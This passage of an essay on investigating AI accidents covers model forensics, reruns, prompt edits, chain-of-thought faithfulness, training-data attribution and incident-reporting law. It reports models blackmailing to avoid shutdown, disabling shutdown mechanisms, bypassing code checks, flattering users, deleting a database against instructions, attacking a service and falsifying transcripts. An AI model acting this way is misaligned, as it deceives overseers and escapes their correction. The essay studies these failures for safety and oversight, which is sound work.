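Leveson found that several of the spacecraft boards implicated software without asking in any depth how the error had got there. Learned systems make this gap worse because they have no faulty line of code to find, so investigators may describe what the system did wrong and treat the description as an explanation. The NTSB came close to this when it wrote that identifying objects is a challenging task for automated driving systems.

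The developer of a learned system can also get rid of an error without understanding it, by adding examples and retraining until the error no longer appears in tests. AECL, by contrast, had to find the Therac-25's faulty counter before repairing it. After such retraining, outsiders cannot judge whether the correction will work in the next case, as with Uber's later software.

Investigators can sometimes explain how a defect arose. OpenAI was able to link its research model's behaviour to rewards in training because it had kept training records. An inquiry that requests only the finished system will get no further than identifying the defect, however capable its investigators are.

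### Blaming the nearest human

In August 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain collided with an oil tanker near the Strait of Malacca, and ten sailors died. The US Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software, according to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents. The Navy's review criticised "a tendency of designers to add automation" without considering its effect on operators who were used to older equipment.

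Investigators are sometimes right to name a human error. NHTSA had good evidence from crash recorders that many Toyota drivers had pressed the wrong pedal. Investigators leave a gap when they stop at the error and do not ask what made it likely, a question the NTSB did ask in its Tempe investigation.

This blind spot stays much the same if a person supervises the learned system, because people are poor at watching for rare failures whether a programmer wrote the rules or the system learned them. Investigators may be slightly more tempted to blame the operator and look no further, because a video of someone looking at her phone is far easier to interpret than a classifier's parameters.

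An AI agent may have no human operator, and nobody was steering the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Investigators could still blame the employees who let the test continue, or blame the agents as if they were disobedient staff. Saying that the agents wanted to cheat would not explain why so many copies of the same model behaved this way.

### Needing to reproduce the behaviour

AECL reassured the hospital in Tyler when its engineers could not reproduce the first overdose. American officials likewise announced that Toyota's electronics were not to blame after NASA failed to find a fault that would open the throttle. AECL and the officials both gave too much weight to the lack of a demonstrated fault.

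Learned systems could make investigators' work easier here, because a developer can copy a model's parameters exactly. Investigators with a copy could run the same task thousands of times and change one condition at a time, which nobody could do with a patient or a stock market.

They would need many runs, because a language model may behave differently each time it attempts a task. If dangerous behaviour appears in a share *p* of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is

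1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a behaviour appears once in 1,000 runs, 3,000 runs give about a 95% chance of seeing it. That is a modest number for OpenAI, which ran tens of thousands of agents in its July test. Toyota's testers would have had to drive about 4.2 billion miles to have the same chance of seeing one case of unintended acceleration, if it occurred at the rate owners reported.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that investigators have recreated the right conditions. At Hugging Face, those conditions included hundreds of other agents exchanging messages, so running a single copy might show nothing unusual. The agents had also changed their behaviour because they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts, so a model that treats a rerun as a test may behave differently than it did in the original incident. Investigators also need access to the model, which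 METR could not get.

Even a perfect rerun shows only that the behaviour happens, and investigators would still have to work out why.

Transcripts could also help. METR could read the agents' commands, messages and reasoning, whereas neither the Therac-25 nor the Camry kept a record of what its software was doing.

This advantage applies mainly to agents that write down their reasoning. A classifier like Uber's outputs a label with no explanation. Transcripts are also less trustworthy than flight recorder data, since the agents falsified entries in some of theirs. Someone must keep the records too, and OpenAI had erased the agents' earlier message board.

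### Trusting the maker's account

Investigators of hand-written software already depended heavily on manufacturers. But an outside expert with the source code could, in principle, check a manufacturer's claims, as Barr did with Toyota's figure for the Camry's stack.

This gap gets worse with learned systems, because the code is only a small part of what outside investigators need. To find out how a behaviour arose, they may also need the training examples, the rewards, earlier versions of the model and enough computing power to repeat parts of the training. The developer has all of these and may regard some as trade secrets.

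The developer of a learned system may also not know why it behaved as it did. AECL's programmer could presumably have explained why he wrote the Therac-25's counter as he did, if anybody had managed to question him. Uber's engineers may not have known why their system classified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle. Investigators would then have to distinguish a developer that is withholding an explanation from one that has none, and the two can look very similar from outside.

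Investigators can still test whether the developer has given them everything, as METR did with its random sample of messages. Such a sample can show that records are missing, but investigators cannot use it to check the developer's explanation of what happened in training.

### Looking for one faulty part

Leveson found that the spacecraft accident reports emphasised failed parts as the cause and redundancy as the remedy. Yet in most of these accidents, the hardware and software had worked as specified, and the damage came from their combined behaviour. The Flash Crash is an even clearer example of damage arising this way.

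This problem is likely to grow as learned systems begin to interact directly. *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, an essay applying Perrow's theory to AI, argues that AI systems are already highly complex and will interact more as they spread. The later attack on Hugging Face fits this argument well.

Removing OpenAI's research model would probably not have removed the danger, because agents running on two other models also misused the shared service. Investigators of learned systems may miss this kind of problem if they treat a whole model as the faulty part.

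The evidence may also be harder to collect next time. If agents from several rival companies cause the damage, investigators will have to assemble the record from all of those companies, as they did for the stock market.

### Treating incidents separately

The Therac-25 overdoses continued partly because nobody connected one hospital's report with another's. Later developers did not always learn from the overdoses. Under the year 2003, Prokop lists another company's radiotherapy system whose software delivered lethal doses when users entered data in an unexpected way, and she attributes 15 deaths to it.

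Engineers at organisations that need very reliable software describe the same weakness today. For *Learning From Software Failures* (2025), Anandayuvaraj, Lund and colleagues interviewed ten engineers at a national space research centre and five at other organisations. They found that teams learned from failures informally and inconsistently, and that some failures kept recurring as a result. Engineers were short of time, knowledge was lost when colleagues left, and documents were scattered. Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common this is, and two of the interviewees co-wrote the study. But the research centre's department is responsible for software quality on space missions, so one would expect it to do better than most.

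None of these reasons depends on how the software came to behave as it did, so this gap carries over to learned systems, where its consequences could be more serious. Every copy of a language model has the same parameters, so a tendency that appears in one company's test may be present wherever that model is running, and a developer that treats each incident as a curiosity would miss this.

Outsiders are in a worse position because they see only the incidents that companies disclose. Linking incidents can also mislead investigators, since two models may do similar things for different reasons. Investigators would need to know which model was involved in each incident and how it had changed since the previous one.

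### Were the cases chosen because something was missed?

We cannot use the cases in the table to estimate how often inquiries miss something, because we chose those cases for their gaps. They are also famous partly because somebody later found fault with the official account.

The choice of cases matters less when two groups examined much of the same evidence, as NASA and Barr did with the Camry's software, because that comparison doesn't depend on how well other inquiries were done. Some of the investigations also did well, such as the ATSB's on Qantas Flight 72 and the Milstar board's.

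Selection effects can also hide gaps. A lawsuit, a whistleblower or a committee of Congress exposed many of the omissions in the table. If nobody sues or reopens the evidence, a poor report can look complete for decades.

Prokop's list would allow a fairer count, because her teams chose incidents for how the software had behaved, not for how well anyone had investigated it. She left open why the software was written as it was, but a researcher could count how many of the official reports on her 55 incidents answer that question. The count would still provide little evidence about learned systems, because the list does not include the Tempe crash and nearly all of its incidents involve spacecraft, rockets and aircraft with conventional software.

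The judgements about learned systems rest on only two cases, Tempe and Hugging Face, and on what is known about how such systems work. The least certain judgement is that reproduction will become easier, because outside investigators did not get to run the model themselves in either case.

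## How to investigate behaviour that nobody programmed

Since 2025, researchers who can run a model themselves have become much better at finding out why it behaved as it did. They have mostly studied odd or embarrassing behaviour in tests, but accident investigators could use the same methods.

### Preserving what a rerun needs

Investigators first need to keep the model and everything it was working with when it misbehaved. An August 2026 post, *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, calls this kind of work "model forensics" and recommends keeping at least the full record of messages and a snapshot of the file system. Investigators also need the exact version of the model, its settings, and its system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before every conversation).

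Even a complete copy may not be enough if an agent used live websites or other people's computers, because these will have changed. The post suggests having a language model make up the missing replies. Investigators would then be studying a reconstruction, and would have to check that the invented replies had not changed the result.

A company's first response to harm is usually to withdraw or retrain the model. If it stores a copy first, it can stop the harm and still preserve the evidence.

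### How many reruns are enough

The number of reruns that investigators need depends on how rare the behaviour is. If it appears in a share *p* of independent runs, a 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p.

| How often the behaviour appears | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| Once in 10 runs | 29 |
| Once in 100 | 299 |
| Once in 1,000 | 2,995 |
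| Once in 1,000,000 | About 3 million |

If investigators run a system 3,000 times without seeing a behaviour, they can be fairly confident that it appears less than once in 1,000 runs. But if people use the system a million times a day, the behaviour could still happen hundreds of times a day.

Explaining a rare behaviour takes far more runs than seeing it. Suppose investigators suspect that one sentence in the prompt doubles the behaviour's rate from one in 2,000 runs to one in 1,000. They would need about 47,000 runs with the sentence and 47,000 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, according to the usual formula for comparing two proportions.

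Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, has a shortcut for investigators who have copies of a model from before and after a training update. It exaggerates the difference between the two versions each time the model chooses a word. Investigators may then need far fewer samples to find a behaviour that normally appears once in a million. The results can show that the update pushed the model towards the behaviour, but not how often the released model would do it.

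### Changing one condition at a time

When investigators can reproduce a behaviour, they can change the situation and see whether the behaviour stops. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. When explaining a short program, Gemma, an open model from Google, misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 runs. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30 runs. It had apparently relied on the names rather than the arithmetic.

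The researchers automated this work with an AI agent that proposes explanations for a surprising behaviour and tests them with 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, for about $1 to $2 per case. They collect 30 responses for each prompt, which is enough to detect common behaviour but would usually miss anything that happens less than once in 50 runs.

They also warn that many of the resulting explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. An edit to the prompt can change several things at once, and some behaviour shifts for no apparent reason, as when a small change of wording changes the name of a story's heroine from Sarah to Anna. The explanations also cover only what in the prompt set off the behaviour, not how the model came to respond to it that way.

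Edits can show that alarming behaviour has an ordinary cause. The warning-shot post lists ten examples. In one, models working on maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, which looked like self-preservation. They stopped when the researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority over the problems. In another, Hopman and colleagues removed a line telling Claude Opus 4.1 to consider how its situation affected its ability to keep pursuing its goals, and the model's blackmail rate in a test fell from 86% to 18%.

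The post distinguishes a mistake, in which a system causes harm without realising it, from misalignment, in which it knowingly violates the user's intent. The distinction affects the remedy, because a simple block on dangerous commands may stop a confused agent, but a determined one would look for a way round it. The post's category of "benign" explanations is broad, however. One of the ten is that a model was so eager to finish its task that it took risks its user would not have approved, which an accident investigator would probably consider a serious finding.

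The researchers' case study shows how to test a motive. They asked Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, to add an automatic check to a code library that already contained many errors. These errors blocked its work, and in 13% of runs it got round the check instead of fixing them. It did this less often when there were fewer errors to fix, as expected if it was avoiding work. It never advised another programmer to leave the errors alone, which it should sometimes have done if it had misunderstood the task.

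The investigators then looked for a cover-up by letting the model choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. It did not choose a narrower review after cheating. They concluded that the model was what they called lazy, and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment. They admit they could easily be wrong, because the model may have recognised the test or not understood the choice. *Model Incrimination*, the conference paper behind the post, provides six test environments in which investigators can practise such investigations.

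### What the written reasoning leaves out

METR learned most of what it knew about the agents' motives by reading their chains of thought. Researchers can test how complete a model's chain of thought is by planting a hint in a question, such as "the answer is C". If the model changes its answer to C, the hint influenced it, so its chain of thought should mention the hint.

Chen and colleagues ran this test in 2025 and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open models, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases where it had changed their answer.

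The kind of hint also made a large difference. Models acknowledged 35.5% of what Young calls consistency hints and 53.9% of hints that appealed to their tendency to agree with the user. The exact percentages depend on the classification method, and three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. All these tests use multiple-choice questions, so the rates may be quite different for an agent that works on one task for hours.

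According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), models sometimes make a mistake in a written calculation, correct it without writing the correction down, and still reach the right answer. Investigators who followed the written steps would be studying a calculation that did not produce the answer.

The reasoning is still useful. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites METR's finding that giving monitors access to it raised the average share of cases they caught from 52% to 80%. Investigators should treat a motive that appears in the text as a good lead and test it by changing the conditions. The absence of a motive is much weaker evidence. If a model mentions a hint 40% of the time when the hint has influenced it, and never mentions it otherwise, then silence reduces the odds that the hint mattered by only 40%.

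Training may make a model's written reasoning less reliable. If a developer's grading software has access to this reasoning and bases rewards partly on it, the model may learn to write acceptable reasons without changing what it does. OpenAI discovered that its grading software had accidentally had access to the reasoning in some training runs. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* adds that Anthropic, which makes Claude, had exposed three models' reasoning to such software in 8% of their reinforcement learning episodes. An investigator would therefore want to know how a model was trained before relying on its written reasoning.

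Newer models may also write down less of their reasoning. OpenAI's Astra is substantially better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without a chain of thought, and better at controlling what its chain of thought contains. The warning-shot post points out that investigators use the written reasoning to come up with theories as well as to check them, so without it they might not know what to ask.

### Looking inside the model

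As a model processes text, it computes large sets of internal numbers called activations. Several tools translate these into words, so in principle an investigator could find a cause of the model's behaviour that doesn't appear in any text it wrote.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three such tools on behaviour that had arisen naturally. An AI agent read a transcript and a proposed edit to the prompt, and predicted whether the edit would change the behaviour. It did no better with any of the tools than with the transcript alone. The result was the same with two target models and three families of predicting model, and it did not change when another AI spent a night adjusting the instructions and settings.

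The tools usually described both the behaviour and the feature of the prompt that caused it, but rarely connected them. One tool's output explicitly linked the two for only 0.6% of the edits that had changed the behaviour. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier studies where researchers deliberately trained a model to hide a quirk. They may therefore be better at finding a strong, artificial tendency than at explaining an ordinary error.

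The test used small open models, and the predicting agent could read the activations but not change them. Even so, investigators who can run the model should probably start by editing the prompt, which takes little effort and gives a direct answer.

### From a behaviour back to its training

The methods described so far can identify what triggered a behaviour. To find out where the behaviour came from, investigators need the training data, the rewards and, ideally, copies of the model from different stages of training.

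Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* studied OLMo 2, whose developer publishes the model's training data and intermediate versions, so all the necessary data was available. At one stage of training, the model refused requests such as writing false information about a competitor. After the next stage, it often complied, provided the request also included a formatting instruction such as "no more than 50 words".

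In that stage, the developer had trained the model to prefer one answer in each pair. Goodfire's researchers measured how the model's activations differed between refusing and complying, and searched 378,000 training pairs for the same difference. Many of the closest matches looked mislabelled, because the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

They then tested the explanation by retraining. Removing the 30,000 closest matches, about 8% of the data, reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs instead reduced it by 78%. Twenty other AI models had generated the training answers, and leaving out the data from the worst four reduced the behaviour by 84%. This is unusually good evidence that the training data caused the behaviour, although no single change accounted for all of it.

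OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation into why its commercial models, starting with GPT-5.1, mentioned goblins and gremlins increasingly often. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as other responses.

OpenAI compared training outputs that mentioned the creatures with outputs for the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with creatures higher. OpenAI had applied that reward only to the Nerdy personality, but mentions of the creatures also increased by nearly the same proportion in outputs without that personality. OpenAI thinks the habit spread partly because it reused the models' own outputs as training examples for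 later models.

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, but it had already begun training GPT-5.5 by the time it found the cause. The new model also showed the pattern, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against it in Codex, its coding tool. The evidence that the reward caused the pattern is strong, but OpenAI did not report training the same model again without that reward, which would have settled the question.

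In 2025, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer in tests to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers three explanations. Safety training might have rewarded such behaviour by accident, or the models might have picked it up from other parts of their later training. The third explanation is that nearly all the safety training consisted of ordinary chat, so when the models had to use tools on their own, they fell back on what they had absorbed from the text they were first trained on, including science fiction about dangerous AIs.

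They now think the gap was largely responsible. Adding descriptions of tools to existing safety exercises substantially reduced the misbehaviour. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The first result supports the explanation fairly directly, but the second is weaker evidence because that training might reduce blackmail whatever its original cause.

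They also found that a repair can hide the problem it was meant to solve. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations much like the blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations unlike those in its training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. So investigators should be wary when a company shows, as Uber did after Tempe, that its new model handles the original accident correctly.

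### GPT-4o becomes a flatterer

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the release on 25 April, changed the system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including ones to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI suspected that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

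Suppose, for example, that the main reward scores an honest answer 3 points above a flattering one, and that two new signals each favour the flattering answer by 2. If only one of the new signals is added, the honest answer still wins by 1. With both, the flattering answer wins by 1, and training pushes the model towards it. If something like this happened, the sycophancy was emergent behaviour, and testing each change separately would not have revealed it.

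The update passed most of its tests. It generally scored well on prepared sets of questions, and the small number of users OpenAI gave it to seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mainly covered direct harm by malicious users, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.

That last result should have carried little weight. OpenAI judged the trial partly by thumbs-up ratings, and the update had trained the model partly to earn them. A model that had learned to please people too much would probably pass.

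Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. The company chose the favourable numbers over their impressions and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let such impressions block a release in future.

OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and reported no experiments to confirm it. Testing it fully would be expensive. Each change can be in or out, so *k* changes give 2ᵏ possible models. OpenAI named three changes "among others", and three alone would give eight. If there were five, there would be

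2⁵ = 32

combinations to train and test. The company says that it often tests changes separately before combining them. It might therefore already have had the original model, five with a single change and the full update, but it would still have had to train the other 25.

Investigators could instead start from the full update and remove one change at a time, which needs only five new models. But this can miss a cause. Suppose three signals each favour flattery by 2 points and the main reward opposes it by 3. Removing any one signal still leaves flattery ahead by 4 to 3, so none of the three appears to be a cause. Investigators could choose a subset of the 32 combinations that would reveal such overlaps, but even the smallest version of this experiment would need the developer's data and computers.

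### Sorting the causes

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods that accident investigators use to study human error, and divides the causes of incidents into three groups. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, including its training data, rewards, system prompt and the ordinary code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors come from the task, such as vague instructions, excessive access or a malicious web page. Cognitive errors are the agent's failures to notice something, understand it, choose a suitable action or carry that action out.

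In July 2025, a coding agent on Replit, a programming platform, reportedly deleted a company's live database after repeated instructions not to change anything. The cognitive error might be that it gave too little weight to the instruction. A contextual factor would be that somebody had given it the power to delete a live database. A system factor might be training that rewarded finishing a task more than respecting limits. Each would need a different remedy, and only the contextual factor is easy to check from outside the company.

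Investigators could easily come to use "cognitive error" the way they have used "human error", as a label that ends the search for causes. Ezell and colleagues guard against this by treating cognitive errors as the last link in a chain that begins with the other two groups. They also stress that these categories describe an agent's visible behaviour and do not imply a human-like mind. They admit that their list is incomplete and that researchers still understand little about how agents fail.

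The framework is most useful for deciding what developers should keep:

- **Activity logs:** everything that went into and came out of the model and the other parts of the agent, with times and any written reasoning.
- **Records of the system:** the exact version, how the developer trained and tested it, and a log of what changed in each update.
- **Records of tools:** what the agent tried to do with each tool, what came back, any errors, and the state of the tool before and after.

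For serious incidents, they also want developers to give investigators secure access to the same version of the model, running under the same conditions as in the incident. A user's report could leave out private material, which the developer would store in case investigators asked for it.

Deciding how long to keep logs is harder, because they are expensive to store and may contain private conversations. In 2025 Anthropic normally kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies. Under agreements with some customers, it stored nothing. Ezell and colleagues suggest a default period similar to Anthropic's 30 days, with longer storage when agents do risky work or an investigation begins. Thirty days would often be too short for a developer's own tests. For example, the first note on the message board that OpenAI's agents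 built dates from 12 May 2026, ten weeks before the company learned who had attacked Hugging Face.

### Who can demand the evidence

Public records cannot replace such access. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents in *The Agent Incident Registry*, including 92 safety failures with no attacker. They caution that the registry cannot show how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble or how many failures stayed private. It can help investigators find similar cases, but it seldom contains the logs they would need to compare them.

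According to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents from 2 August 2026. But the EU has postponed the main requirements for those systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must separately report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and a code of practice gives the details. Under a 2025 draft of that code, these reports would include the chain of events and an analysis of root causes, but Ezell and colleagues noted that the EU had not explained how to do such an analysis.

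The act also requires high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months. It does not specify that the logs must include an agent's tool use, changes to its memory or the work it hands to other agents. Pustozerova and colleagues add that six months may be too short for an attack that builds up slowly.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury, which the attack on Hugging Face did not. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls can also count, but only if the deception substantially raises the risk of a catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The law does not give the state the right to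 run the model.

Members of Congress want to go further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also place government evaluators inside AI companies.

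Two AI companies have already given outside evaluators access voluntarily. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access much like its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Goodfire, Apollo Research and Transluce. These organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information or ask for a delay.

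These agreements improve on the Hugging Face case, in which OpenAI and the investigators had to settle terms after the attack. Evaluators who already work inside a company know which logs exist and can ask for them before anyone deletes them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that they could also check which of its AI agents the company monitors, and whether its training practices are making written reasoning less reliable. Both would be useful to know before an accident. But the company still decides whom to admit and, in OpenAI's case, has to agree on the questions.

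A safety board such as the NTSB can subpoena evidence and choose its own questions without a company's permission. METR's critics wanted an AI investigator to have similar powers, and the strongest argument for this is that the developer could no longer exclude training from the inquiry.

Besides legal powers, a board that obtained a model would need a secure place to run it, enough computing power to rerun it thousands of times, and staff who knew how to change one condition at a time. To test whether something in training caused the behaviour, the board would probably have to ask the developer to retrain the model under supervision, much as the NTSB relies on manufacturers to test their own equipment. Since a subpoena cannot recover deleted files, the board would also need a rule requiring companies to preserve models and training records from the moment an incident occurred.
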